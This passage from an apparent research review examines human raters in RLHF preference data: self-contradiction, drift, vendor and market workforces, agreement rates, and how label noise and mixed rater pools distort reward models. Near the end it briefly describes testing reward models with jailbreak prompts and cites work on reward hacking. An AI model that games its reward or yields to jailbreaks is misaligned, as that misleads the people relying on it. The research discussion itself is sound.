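| Topic of the pair | Raters compared | Mean harm score, first wording | Mean harm score, second wording | Raters more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 100 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Security research | 90 | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
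| Nuclear reactor | 91 | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

The last two rows have similar values in the final column, but the average scores for the two wordings differ much in only one of them. For the security prompts, the averages are almost equal, so raters who found the first wording worse must have roughly balanced those who found the second worse. For the reactor prompts, the first wording scored 15 points higher on average. The mention of ignored alarms may have swayed raters, or they may have seen a real difference that the researchers did not. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

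### The 44 exact repeats

The cleanest evidence comes from 44 PRISM cases in which a rater scored the same answer to the same prompt, from the same model, more than once. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100. Across these cases, the gap between the two scores ranged from 15 to 90 points and averaged 35.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases by what they thought had gone wrong. They attributed 25 of them (57%), including the "Hello" scores, to non-attitudes, meaning that the rater had no real opinion and gave a score because the task required one. The idea goes back to a 1964 study by Converse, who found that people's answers to the same political questions, asked months apart, were only weakly related.

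Another 14 cases (32%) were constructed preferences, which a person forms on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. One rater gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem balanced or evasive, and the rater may have noticed one quality the first time and the other the second.

Four cases (9%) were measurement artifacts, such as scores of 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the user's question. The rater had probably not read it properly the first time or had misunderstood the scale. In the last case, the rater had a genuine but unsettled opinion and gave 63 and 85 to an answer that agreed with a political statement.

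These percentages describe only failures, because the researchers selected the 44 cases for having scores at least 15 points apart. The researchers don't report how many exact repeats raters scored consistently, so we can't tell how often raters contradicted themselves. The rate would be 88% if there were 50 exact repeats in all, but about 4% if there were 1,000. Some cases also come from the same person, since three scores for one greeting make three pairs.

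The classes depend on the researchers' judgement. All 18 cases involving greetings and similar small talk were classed as non-attitudes, which the researchers take as support for their scheme. But they had decided beforehand that nobody could plausibly hold a preference about a greeting, so the result largely follows from their definitions. They acknowledge that other people might classify borderline cases differently and that they cannot tell from the scores what a rater was thinking.

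The repeats also don't show whether raters' standards drifted. PRISM took each person 70 minutes on average, including a long survey, so the two scores were probably minutes apart. Some identical answers may have appeared on the same screen, because after the first turn of a conversation raters scored two answers from the same model together. A list of gaps between scores doesn't show whether later scores tended to be higher or lower.

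A shift in a rater's scores changes a preference label only if it reverses the order of the two answers. If the score for one answer falls from 87 to 54, for example, the choice changes only when the competing answer scores between those numbers. Comparisons could therefore be more stable than scores. They could also have their own errors, since Ghafouri and colleagues cite experiments from 1971 in which people chose one option but gave the other a higher number.

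### Consistency and lenient harm ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues also claim that inconsistency has a direction. For this they sorted the PluriHarms prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater in each theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within a theme / expected variance if prompts were grouped at random

A ratio near zero means the rater gave similar scores to everything in the theme, while a ratio of 1 means the theme made no difference. Raters with ratios below the median scored prompts 13.2 points more harmful than the rest did, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average harm score was −0.65. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio, so a requester could not screen for it in advance.

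The researchers conclude that unstable raters are more lenient. But the ratio compares scores for different prompts, not repeated scores for the same one. Suppose a theme contains a question about background checks for gun buyers and a request for help with smuggling guns. A rater who gives both 80 has a variance of zero and counts as perfectly consistent. A rater who gives the background check question 10 and the smuggling request 90 has a higher ratio and a lower average, 50 instead of 80. The second rater looks inconsistent and lenient because they recognized that the background check question is innocent.

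PluriHarms contains many such contrasts because Li and colleagues wanted prompts at every level of harm. Raters' average scores followed the intended levels, with a rank correlation of 0.59. Some of the link between high ratios and lenient scores may therefore come from raters who pay attention to details rather than topics.

To see whether the difference matters, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote, counting any score above 50 as "harmful". They compared votes drawn from all raters with votes drawn only from the more consistent half. According to the main text, removing the less consistent half reversed the majority label for 18.6% of prompts.

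The appendix reports a smaller number, 17 reversals, or 11% of the 150 prompts. Another 11 prompts reversed when the researchers kept only the inconsistent half of the raters. The headline figure may come from adding the two, which gives 28, or 18.7%, but those 11 reversals did not result from filtering out inconsistent raters.

Even 11% would be a substantial change, but the dataset makes reversals unusually likely. Li and colleagues aimed to place 64% of the prompts at the three middle levels of harm, where a few points can change the result of a vote. Ordinary user requests would include many more clear cases. The filter also removes the raters who give lower harm scores, so it isn't neutral. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

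### Strain that raters share

The standards of a whole pool could also shift together, which is a different problem from inconsistency within an hour. As one possible cause, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesise in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that prolonged distressing work changes what raters want from an answer. Raters under strain may come to favour answers that acknowledge feelings at once, validate the user unconditionally and put off practical advice.

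Raters could encounter distressing material in preference work, when prompts concern abuse or suicide, or they could already be strained by other work, such as moderating violent content for the same vendor. Reports on content moderators describe heavy workloads, disturbing material and little support. There is much less evidence about people who compare answers from language models, and none of it shows that strain has altered their labels.

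The arithmetic explains why the authors worry. If a share f of labels comes from strained raters, and strain raises the chance of choosing the more validating answer by δ, the pool's rate becomes:

p̄ = p₀ + fδ

If a 15-point shift affects 20% of labels, a 50% preference becomes 53%. Hiring more raters who work under the same conditions would not remove this three-point difference, even if each rater judged independently. If raters under the same vendor also judge similarly, the pool is equivalent to fewer independent raters. For example, a correlation of 0.1 within groups of 200 makes 1,000 raters equivalent to about 48. All these values are illustrative.

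The most direct of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's five predictions is that the more distressing content a rater has seen, the more they will prefer validating answers. Testing this requires vendors' private records of what each rater saw and when.

The other four concern the trained models. The validating style should be strongest when users write about trauma or loneliness and weak on neutral questions. Models whose raters came from different groups and worked under different conditions should differ most on prompts about trauma. Affected models should offer more validation relative to practical advice, and should be less likely to refuse when it is unclear whether a message is a safety risk or a plea for support.

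No data are available yet. The planned pilot would collect five answers to each of 200 prompts from each of three versions of one open model, taken from successive stages of its training. It would mainly test whether software can measure the proposed style reliably. It cannot show that strained raters caused the style, as the proposal states. Another language model, GPT-4o, supplied the preference ratings for the newly generated comparisons in this model's training, so any change at that stage could have come from GPT-4o instead of from strained raters.

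The prediction about exposure would be hard to test even with full records, because exposure accumulates while raters also gain practice, guidelines change and new models arrive. Selection could also affect the results, since raters who find the material hardest may quit. A useful test would be to follow individual raters and compare those with high and low exposure who judge the same kind of material at the same time.

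### Moving raters and moving material

Raters can also seem to become careless when the pairs they compare have only become harder to judge. Requesters usually collect comparisons from the model they are training, so the pairs change as the model improves. Suppose the better answer leads by two points on the Bradley-Terry scale in an early pair and by half a point in a later one. The chance that a rater picks it falls from 88% to 62%, and agreement between two independent raters falls from 79% to 53%, barely above chance.

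PRISM contains a small example of this effect. In the first turn of each conversation, raters scored answers from up to four different models. In later turns, they scored two answers from the model they had liked best. Kirk and colleagues found that these later answers were more alike and received closer scores. Within a conversation, the same rater gave closer scores in later turns because the answers differed less.

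A change of topic can have a similar effect. In PRISM, zephyr-7b did well in conversations about controversial subjects and poorly when people could ask about anything, while claude-2 did the opposite. If a requester sent raters more controversial prompts in June than in January, zephyr-7b would seem to have become more popular even if no rater's standards had changed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk therefore count a shift in labels as evidence for their hypothesis only if it remains after controlling for topic, model version and guideline changes.

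Changes in the material can also hide drift. If raters become less careful while the pairs become easier, their agreement may not change. New models can cause real drift too, because people who see better answers every week may come to expect more.

A rater's labels can reverse completely even when the rater's standard stays fixed. Suppose a rater thinks the ideal answer is 400 words long and always picks whichever answer is closer to that. In January the model writes answers of 200 and 300 words, so the rater always picks the longer one. By June the answers have grown to 500 and 600 words, and the rater always picks the shorter one. The rater seems to have switched from preferring long answers to preferring short ones, but if the requester showed the January pairs again, the rater would still choose the 300-word answers.

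## Market, contracted and expert raters compared

A developer that switches to a different pool of raters may see its labels change immediately, even if no rater's standards have changed. The size of the change depends on who the raters are, how the developer chose them and what it told them. OpenAI and Anthropic described their raters in fair detail in papers published between 2019 and 2022. Each project had its own task and rules, so these papers can't show which kind of workforce is best.

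### Two OpenAI projects on Reddit posts

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a language model to continue stories in a cheerful or vivid style and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. The labels came through the vendor Scale AI, with raters picking the best of four texts. The researchers sent Scale AI written instructions and about 100 examples they had labelled themselves, and left quality control to the vendor.

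Scale first taught the task to a few trusted raters. It then mixed items on which several of them agreed into the work of a larger group of freelancers, and dropped the freelancers who did badly on those items. This tests how well freelancers handle clear cases, because items on which trusted raters disagree never become test questions. The test items also became easier to spot as training changed the model, because they came from the original version and the other items came from the current one.

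The project's speed made poor work harder to catch. The researchers kept at least 1,000 requests waiting for raters and retrained the reward model 19 times as labels arrived. By the time Scale identified a weak rater, some of that person's labels could already have gone into training. The researchers often learned of a drop in quality only after a training run had finished.

An earlier version of the task asked raters for scores from 1 to 10. Those scores drifted as raters got used to the changing model's output. This kind of shift in strictness cancels out when raters choose between answers instead.

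Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, kept the Reddit posts but worked with raters very differently. They recruited raters through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling services, Scale and Lionbridge, and paid them by the hour. New raters began with paid training on a shared set of summaries. For some pairs, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the raters who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

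After training, each rater got 10% to 20% of their questions from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare raters and show them where they disagreed. Raters could ask questions in a chat room, at office hours or sometimes on a video call. The researchers kept good raters for the whole project and fired the weakest. They thank 36 contractors by name, so there were at least 36 raters, and the 64,832 published comparisons average at most about 1,800 per rater.

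This much coaching suited the project because Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary by their own judgement. They hired people to apply that judgement at scale, so a rater with different tastes was, for this purpose, making errors.

The researchers also watched for drift. Most batches included pairs that set a summary from an early model against a Reddit user's reference summary. The rate at which raters preferred one to the other stayed roughly constant, within noise. This is some evidence that the pool's average preferences were stable, but it is weaker evidence about individual raters, because opposite shifts would cancel out and the researchers were hiring and firing raters during the same period.

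### Screening for InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI for InstructGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Most prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and some touched on controversial subjects. The researchers wanted raters who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting harmful text, and gave candidates a test. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers disclose, the test mainly measured how often candidates agreed with the researchers in flagging sensitive text and ranking answers.

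*Decoding Alignment* reports that 75% of the resulting pool were under 35 and about 90% had a degree, with 53% based in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States. In the earlier summary project, by contrast, 45% of the 21 raters who answered a voluntary survey were American and 30% were Filipino.

InstructGPT raters ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 pairwise labels. Ouyang and colleagues found the labels within a ranking so closely correlated that the reward model overfitted when they shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset. If the 40 raters shared the 33,000 training prompts equally, each ranked about 825 sets of answers.

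The researchers also hired a second group from the same vendors without the screening test. The screened raters agreed with each other less often than the unscreened raters did (72.6% against 77.3% of the time), even though the test had rewarded agreement with the researchers. The gap is larger than the stated margins of about 1.5 points on each figure.

The test may have worked as intended and brought in people who notice more ways for an answer to be harmful, which gives them more to disagree about. The pairs may also have differed, because the second group produced none of the training data. In either case, the result is a reason not to treat high agreement as proof of good recruitment.

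### A market pool that behaved like a team

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic used the open market, inviting Mechanical Turk raters in the United States who held Amazon's Masters qualification. Raters chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. They picked the more helpful reply for one dataset, while for the other they tried to elicit harmful replies and picked the more harmful one.

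About 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers read these people's conversations and kept the ones who wrote well and varied their topics, on the theory that they would also judge answers better. They did not select raters for agreement with the researchers' own choices, and mostly let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

The selected raters joined a Slack channel and exchanged emails with the researchers. When they reported that one type of model was slow to reply, the researchers raised the pay. The arrangement now resembled a contract more than an open market, although the work still went through Amazon's site. The published totals come to about 162,000 comparisons. If the same 20 people supplied 80% of them, each made about 6,500 on average.

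This concentration limits how many people's judgements the data represent. Twenty raters who each supplied 4% of the data give an effective number of raters of at most 31, no matter how many occasional raters supplied the rest. Contracted pools can be just as uneven. Five of the 56 contractors who supplied data for *WebGPT* (2021), a system that answered questions using a web browser, produced about half of it, so the effective number was at most 18.

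Bai and colleagues also hired raters on Upwork to do the same task as their Mechanical Turk raters. They found it easier to get very high-quality conversations on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour. Mechanical Turk raters worked much faster and supplied about 80% of the data. The researchers don't report measurements of the difference in quality or speed. The two groups were also paid differently, so hourly pay might have slowed the Mechanical Turk raters too.

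The rater pool changed during the work. The researchers suspect that its quality improved, which complicates their estimate of how much weekly retraining helped the model. The gaps between some models' scores were also narrower than in an earlier experiment. The researchers attribute this mainly to a change in how the models generated text, but they add that the mix of raters may have changed, or that raters who had mostly been using better models may have come to expect more.

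### Full-time raters and a 90% target

*BeaverTails* (2023), a safety dataset, used 70 full-time raters through the vendor AIJet Data. They judged, among other things, whether an answer to a question was harmful. At first the raters and researchers disagreed about whether a harmless answer also had to be correct, and about how an assistant should handle subjects such as gun control. The researchers decided their criteria were too simple and changed them, and agreement in their quality checks rose by about 15%.

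Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. Practice probably explains some of the rise, but the new criteria may have contributed too, and the researchers accepted work only when agreement reached 90%. When a vendor has to reach a threshold to get paid, the final figure will be close to that threshold. The result shows that the vendor could teach 70 people one standard, but not how they would have judged without it.

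### Why agreement rates can't be ranked

The table puts the published agreement rates side by side. A dash means that the paper's account of its labelling gives no figure.

| Project | What raters did | Raters with each other | Raters with researchers | Researchers with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, cheerful stories | Picked the best of four | 38% | 44% | 62% |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Picked the best of four | 46% | 38% | 61% |
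| Stiennon and colleagues, training data | Picked one of two | 72% | 73% | — |
| Stiennon and colleagues, pairs from one early model | Picked one of two | — | 77% | 73% |
| *WebGPT* | Picked one of two, ties allowed | 73% | 74% | — |
| Ouyang and colleagues, screened raters | Ranked four to nine | 72.6% | — | — |
| Bai and colleagues | Picked one of two | — | About 63% | — |

The first two rows come from an appendix. The paper's main text gives 38% and 46% as the rates between raters and researchers, so the labels must be mixed up in either the appendix or the main text.

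The rates depend on at least four things besides the raters, so they don't show that Anthropic's raters were the worst of those who chose between two answers.

The difficulty of the pairs can greatly affect agreement rates. In the summary project, researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest pairs, where both summaries came from the same trained model, and about 80% of the easiest. Suppose two equally good pools of raters have these rates. If one judges 80% easy pairs and 20% hard ones, and the other the reverse, the first will show 77% agreement and the second 68%. That nine-point gap comes entirely from the mix of pairs, and it is nearly as wide as the one between Anthropic's 63% and InstructGPT's 72.6%. Bai and colleagues suspected that their roughly 320 test pairs were a poor sample, since their reward model also did worse on them than on the full test set.

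The treatment of ties also affects measured agreement. Stiennon and colleagues left out pairs on which either person was indifferent, whereas *WebGPT* counted a tie against a choice as 50% agreement. Suppose two people judge 100 pairs, one of them calls 20 pairs a tie, and they agree on 64 of the other 80. The first method gives 64/80, or 80%, and the second gives (64 + 10)/100, or 74%.

Then there is chance. Two people who pick at random from four texts agree 25% of the time, against 50% for two texts. The researchers' 61% agreement on four summaries in 2019 looks much worse than their 73% on two summaries in 2020. After correction for chance, the figures are almost the same:

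(0.61 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.48

(0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46

The last difference is that researchers on the summary project trained raters to match the researchers' own choices, while Anthropic deliberately did not. One would expect a lower agreement rate from raters who are free to follow their own taste. Discussion also raises agreement. When researchers on the summary project discussed comparisons, they agreed about 95% of the time.

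The two OpenAI summary projects come closest to a fair comparison, because they used the same collection of Reddit posts and shared several researchers. Chance-corrected agreement between raters and researchers was 0.17 in the first project, or 0.28 if the figure in the main text is correct, and 0.46 in the training data of the second. The second project's closer contact with raters probably helped, but that project also dropped ties, used larger models, worked in slower batches and drew on more vendors, so how much of the gain came from contact is unknown.

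### The workforces side by side

The next table lists the published figures for each workforce, including findings from earlier sections. A dash means that none of these sources gives a figure.

| | Open market | Contracted raters | Expert raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment and screening | Open call, filtered by approval rate or Masters status. Bai and colleagues also checked writing | Freelancing sites and vendors, with paid training, trials or tests | Vendors vet professionals |
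| Pool size | About 7,300 people within reach of an average psychology laboratory. About 20 did most of Anthropic's work | At least 36 for Reddit summaries, about 40 for InstructGPT, 56 for *WebGPT*, 70 for *BeaverTails* | — |
| Turnover | About 26% of reachable raters left each quarter | — | — |
| Practice per rater | Perhaps 6,500 comparisons for each of Anthropic's busiest 20 | About 825 rankings on average for InstructGPT | — |
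| Contact with the requester | Usually little. Slack and email at Anthropic | Chat rooms, office hours and video calls | — |
| Response time | Median wait of 36 minutes and 4 minutes of work on medical abstracts | About 10 minutes of work per comparison for *WebGPT*. No waiting times | Buyers book scarce subjects weeks ahead |
| Agreement with researchers | About 63% at Anthropic | 73% to 77% in two OpenAI projects, on different pairs | — |
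| Pay | About $9.60 an hour in *Nano* (2022) | $7.02 to $9.09 an hour in *Safe RLHF* (2023) | — |

These projects provide little evidence about expert raters, because none describes choosing raters for professional knowledge of the subject. The *WebGPT* contractors usually had a degree, and the *BeaverTails* raters were experienced at labelling text, but neither makes someone an expert on a medical or legal question.

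*Nano*, a project on steering what a language model writes, paid Mechanical Turk Masters two cents a label, or $79.98 in all for about 4,000 labels. At that rate, a rater would earn $9.60 an hour if each label took 7.5 seconds. The contracted raters in *Safe RLHF*, a project on safety training, earned about two to two and a half times the local average. They worked eight-hour weekdays, and the researchers arranged regular in-person meetings to relieve stress.

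On these figures, the market raters earned slightly more per hour than the contracted ones. This probably has more to do with where the raters lived than with the type of contract, since *Nano* required raters in an English-speaking country and the local average behind the *Safe RLHF* wages works out at about $3.55 an hour. The $9.60 wage was also not typical of the market, as Kummerfeld reports a median wage of $2.54 an hour for Mechanical Turk.

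A developer pays for labels, however, and the task can affect a label's price far more than the wage does. At the *Safe RLHF* wages, a comparison that took ten minutes, as in *WebGPT*, would cost between $1.17 and $1.52, or about 60 to 75 times as much as a label in *Nano*. These figures exclude vendor fees and the cost of staff to manage raters. Stiennon and colleagues report that their training set took thousands of rater hours and much of the researchers' own time, and that the expense kept them from collecting some of the data they wanted for comparison.

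### When expertise helps

An expert is most useful when one answer contains an error that a trained person can see and a layperson can't. Raters also miss errors that anyone could catch. Bai and colleagues told raters that lying isn't helpful, yet the raters often preferred answers with broken web links, which they could have found by clicking. These raters needed time and a reason to check the links, and paying experts to skim the answers instead would not have helped.

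For errors that do require knowledge, a simple calculation shows what an expert could be worth. Suppose one of two medical answers gives a dangerous dose. A physician notices this 90% of the time and a layperson 30% of the time, and anyone who misses it chooses at random. Their chances of picking the safe answer are:

physician: 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%

layperson: 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65%

If laypeople judge independently, matching the reliability of the one physician takes a majority vote of about 27 of them. A physician who charged ten times as much per hour would still cost less than the 27 laypeople.

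The assumption that laypeople choose at random when they miss the error favors the crowd, because a confident wrong answer can easily read better than a cautious right one. If those who miss the error pick the dangerous answer 80% of the time, each layperson is right only 44% of the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2). A majority vote of 27 laypeople then picks the safe answer only about a quarter of the time, and adding more people makes the result worse, so no number of lay labels can replace the physician here.

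Such cases are probably common in medicine and law, where mistakes are serious and there is often no quick way to test an answer. Code is a little different because developers can test it without raters. An experienced programmer still sees problems that tests miss, such as a security hole or a function that will be hard to maintain.

Expertise helps less with judging tone and values. A physician can tell whether a dose is safe, but has no special authority on how a frightened patient would like to hear about it. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) cites research by Zhang and colleagues on two public preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Raters disagreed on more than 30% of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were plain errors. If they disagreed on exactly 30% and a quarter of those disagreements were errors, experts who made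 no mistakes would resolve the disagreement in 7.5% of all examples and leave it in the other 22.5%. They might also correct some unanimous labels, since raters can all miss the same error.

For questions of taste, Xu and colleagues recommend that developers recruit raters the way a pollster recruits a sample, by defining the target population and setting quotas for groups within it. Stiennon and colleagues had earlier said of their own method that researchers could reasonably decide what makes a good summary. But where people disagree about how a model should behave, they thought developers should hire raters from the groups it will affect.

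A developer can also have different groups of raters check for errors and choose between answers. Ziegler and colleagues suggest asking people to describe what is wrong with a summary, because raters who disagree about which problem is worst may still agree that each problem is real. For medical answers, physicians could list the factual errors, and a broader group could then choose among the answers that passed. The broader group would not need medical knowledge, and the physicians' taste in prose would not affect the result.

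### How much developers now disclose

The InstructGPT paper is one of the last detailed accounts of how a company hired, selected and prepared its raters. *Decoding Alignment* found no such information for GPT-4 or OpenAI's later work. Xu and colleagues, relying on a 2025 review of the field, write that developers of major models "virtually stopped reporting" on raters' backgrounds and training after 2022.

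When developers don't disclose who labelled their data, outsiders struggle to explain changes in a model's behaviour. A new version may be wordier than the last because the developer changed the training method or because a vendor moved the labelling to another country, and only the developer and the vendor could tell which.

Public research datasets are more informative, though many still give a single label for each item. HelpSteer2 at first contained only the mean of five raters' scores. Scores of 1, 1, 3, 5 and 5 have the same mean as five scores of 3, so readers could not tell whether the raters were divided or indifferent. An update added the individual scores. PRISM and the 2026 dataset PluriHarms also kept each person's scores, which let Ghafouri and colleagues look for raters who contradicted themselves.

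### Specialist vendors and the loss of a pool

AI laboratories now tend to buy labels from vendors that employ vetted experts, as The Decoder reported when Mechanical Turk closed. Stiennon and colleagues predicted one reason for this in 2020, which was that more capable systems would make subtler mistakes. Raters who could catch an early model's blunders may have little chance of catching these.

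Switching to specialists for every kind of judgement can have side effects. Suppose a general pool prefers the warmer of two medical answers in 60% of pairs, and physicians prefer it in 45%. When the developer switches to physicians, the labels will start to favour the more restrained answer. If the physicians also catch more dangerous doses, the new labels will be better on dosing but merely different on tone, and a single agreement rate will mix the two changes.

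When a quarter of the raters leave in three months, the rest can still judge both old and new material, but when a site closes, no raters remain to do so. Kauffman (2026), who worked full-time on Mechanical Turk and later became an organiser with Turkopticon, describes that site's closure in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, where she argues for better protection of such workers. She writes that only a fraction of raters and requesters saw the banner announcing the closure, and that most raters she met heard the news from each other. Amazon then sent an email on 27 August, about a month before the site closed.

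Requesters with long-running projects on the site had those few weeks to have old and new raters label the same items. Those who didn't can no longer tell whether a later change in the labels came from the raters or the items. A project that drew on two sources, as Anthropic's did in 2022, would have lost most of its raters but kept those on Upwork, and could still compare their labels from before and after the loss.

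## What rater effects do to the reward model and the trained model

The data used to train a reward model usually consist of a prompt, two answers and which answer the rater preferred. They omit who the rater was, when they chose and which version of the instructions they had. Random errors, changes in the rater pool and drift shared across raters all appear in these data as changes in how often each answer wins, but they distort the reward model's scores in different ways.

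### Random errors shrink the gaps between scores

Suppose a share p of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and slips reverse a share e of all labels. A then wins when a rater who prefers A records the choice correctly, or when a rater who prefers B slips:

observed share for A = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

If A would win 80% of the labels without rater error, and raters flip 15% of labels at random, A wins only 71%. The Bradley-Terry score gap is the log-odds of A winning, so it falls from ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39 to ln(0.71/0.29) = 0.90.

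A stays ahead as long as slips reverse fewer than half the labels, but its lead over an even split is smaller, and the developer needs about twice as many labels to detect it. Extra labels bring the estimate closer to 71%, not 80%, so the fitted gap stays near 0.90.

Strong preferences lose the most:

| Raters who prefer A | Score gap without errors | Score gap with 15% errors | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
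| 60% | 0.41 | 0.28 | 30% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 0.90 | 35% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 1.48 | 50% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.68 | 63% |

Even if every rater preferred A, the gap could not exceed 1.73. The gap for a dangerous answer that everybody would reject is therefore only slightly larger than the gap for an answer that 95% would reject.

A developer who knows the error rate, e, can undo the shrinkage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of DPO that subtracts the expected effect of the reversed labels and divides by 1 − 2e. For a single pair, the same correction gives (0.71 − 0.15) / 0.70 = 0.80. But a developer can't work out e from the labels alone, because slips and real disagreement look the same in them. According to the guide, most real error rates are between 5% and 20%. Assuming 5% would give a reward gap of 1.01, and assuming 20% would give 1.73.

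A single error rate is also a simplification. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models the chance of a reversed label as depending on the content and the two answers. If raters reverse 5% of their labels on short jokes and 30% on long technical answers, but prefer the better answer 80% of the time in both cases, the reward model would learn a gap of 1.21 for the jokes and only 0.49 for the technical answers.

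### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) corrupted labels on purpose to measure how much label noise harms models trained for summarization and dialogue. They treated the choices of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as correct, corrupted 5% to 50% of them, and trained a 770-million-parameter language model on the resulting labels with DPO. They then used the same reward model to measure how often the trained model beat its starting version.

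Adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still improved the model at 45% noise but made it worse at 50%. Errors that fell mostly on close pairs did about as much damage as errors spread evenly. The models were small. The judge had been trained on human labels, so the experiment could not detect any bias in those labels.

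Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed the labels on 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF, the public dataset from Anthropic's 2022 project, and trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. The average margin between the scores of chosen and rejected answers halved at an estimated 16% of labels reversed for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. Accuracy on held-out pairs barely changed at first. It fell by 0.9 points in the smaller model with 10% of labels reversed, which a developer could easily overlook.

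The formula above puts the halving point at 25% for small gaps and lower for large ones. The smaller model's halving point is within that range, but the larger model's is above it, at 33%. That figure is rough because Wu estimated both points by fitting a curve to five noise levels, and each model was trained on the data only once. The smaller model's scores also became more correlated with answer length as the labels got worse, rising from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed.

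Wu also reversed labels on only the closest 30% of pairs, which nearly destroyed the signal in both models. Reversing the clearest 30% did much less harm. The two experiments differ, so this doesn't necessarily contradict what Gao and colleagues found about close pairs. A rater who can't decide gets about half of the close pairs wrong, whereas Wu reversed all of them, which is closer to the effect of a consistently biased pool.

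*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports milder effects. Its reward model scored 0.843 on the benchmark RewardBench when trained on the original labels and 0.757 when half the labels were arbitrary. An arbitrary two-way label is right half the time by chance, so this is equivalent to reversing about 25% of the labels. Like Wu's accuracy figures, the RewardBench score measures how often the better answer ranks first, but not by how much.

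Such experiments usually swap the labels on a fixed share of randomly chosen pairs. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) presents this as a model of human labels that are noisy, subjective or contradictory. Random swaps imitate carelessness fairly well, but they can't imitate a pool in which one group prefers short answers, or one in which all the raters have drifted in the same direction.

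### A different pool, with nobody changing their mind

Suppose one group of raters prefers the more concise answer 70% of the time and another group 40% of the time. If the second group supplies 30% of the labels, the concise answer wins

0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 61%

and leads by 0.45 points. If that group's share rises to 60%, the concise answer wins 52% and leads by 0.08. No rater's taste has changed, but the reward model is now almost indifferent to concision. Once the second group supplies more than two thirds of the labels, longer answers score higher. Nobody needs to join or leave for this to happen, because a few busy raters can change the shares by working more hours.

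In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input. Their examples include who the rater was, when the rater chose and how the rater read the instructions. They prove that under ideal conditions, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating another answer.

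This can produce surprising rankings. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Answer | Beats the first rival | Beats the second rival | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, 60% | C, 60% | 60% |
| B | A, 40% | C, 100% | 70% |
| C | A, 40% | B, 0% | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. Without the comparisons with C, A would have scored higher than B. The ranking therefore depends both on the raters and on which other answers the model happened to write. Raters who want A to win have a reason to lie. If the 60% claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would come first.

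Comparisons also don't record how much each rater cares. In one of Siththaranjan and colleagues' examples, a college-admissions assistant can tell students about a grant for low-income families. Suppose 80% of the raters come from richer families and find the information slightly annoying, while for the other 20% it determines whether they can afford college. The reward model would score the answer that omits the grant 1.39 points higher.

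The researchers tested the effect of hidden context on HH-RLHF, where raters judged some pairs on helpfulness and others on harmlessness. They used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer, and measured how often a reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. This happened 52% of the time after training on the helpfulness labels, 4% after training on the harmlessness labels and 25% after training on both. The model trained only on harmlessness labels was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, so a developer can't simply drop the helpfulness labels. The hidden difference here was in the raters' instructions, but two groups of raters with different priorities would produce the same kind of mixture.

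Siththaranjan and colleagues instead use a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. Judging answers by the low end of that range cut the jailbreak rate to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

Forced choices can also hide how many answers raters would accept. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each of the 107 prompts. A majority accepted more than one answer on 79% of prompts. Chua and colleagues link this to Malaysia's cultural diversity, but raters accepted 65% of all answers, and accepting answers at random at that rate would give about the same result, 80% of prompts. The study shows that an answer can lose a comparison and still be acceptable, but it can't show that culture explains which answers people accepted.

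### Training on feedback from different groups

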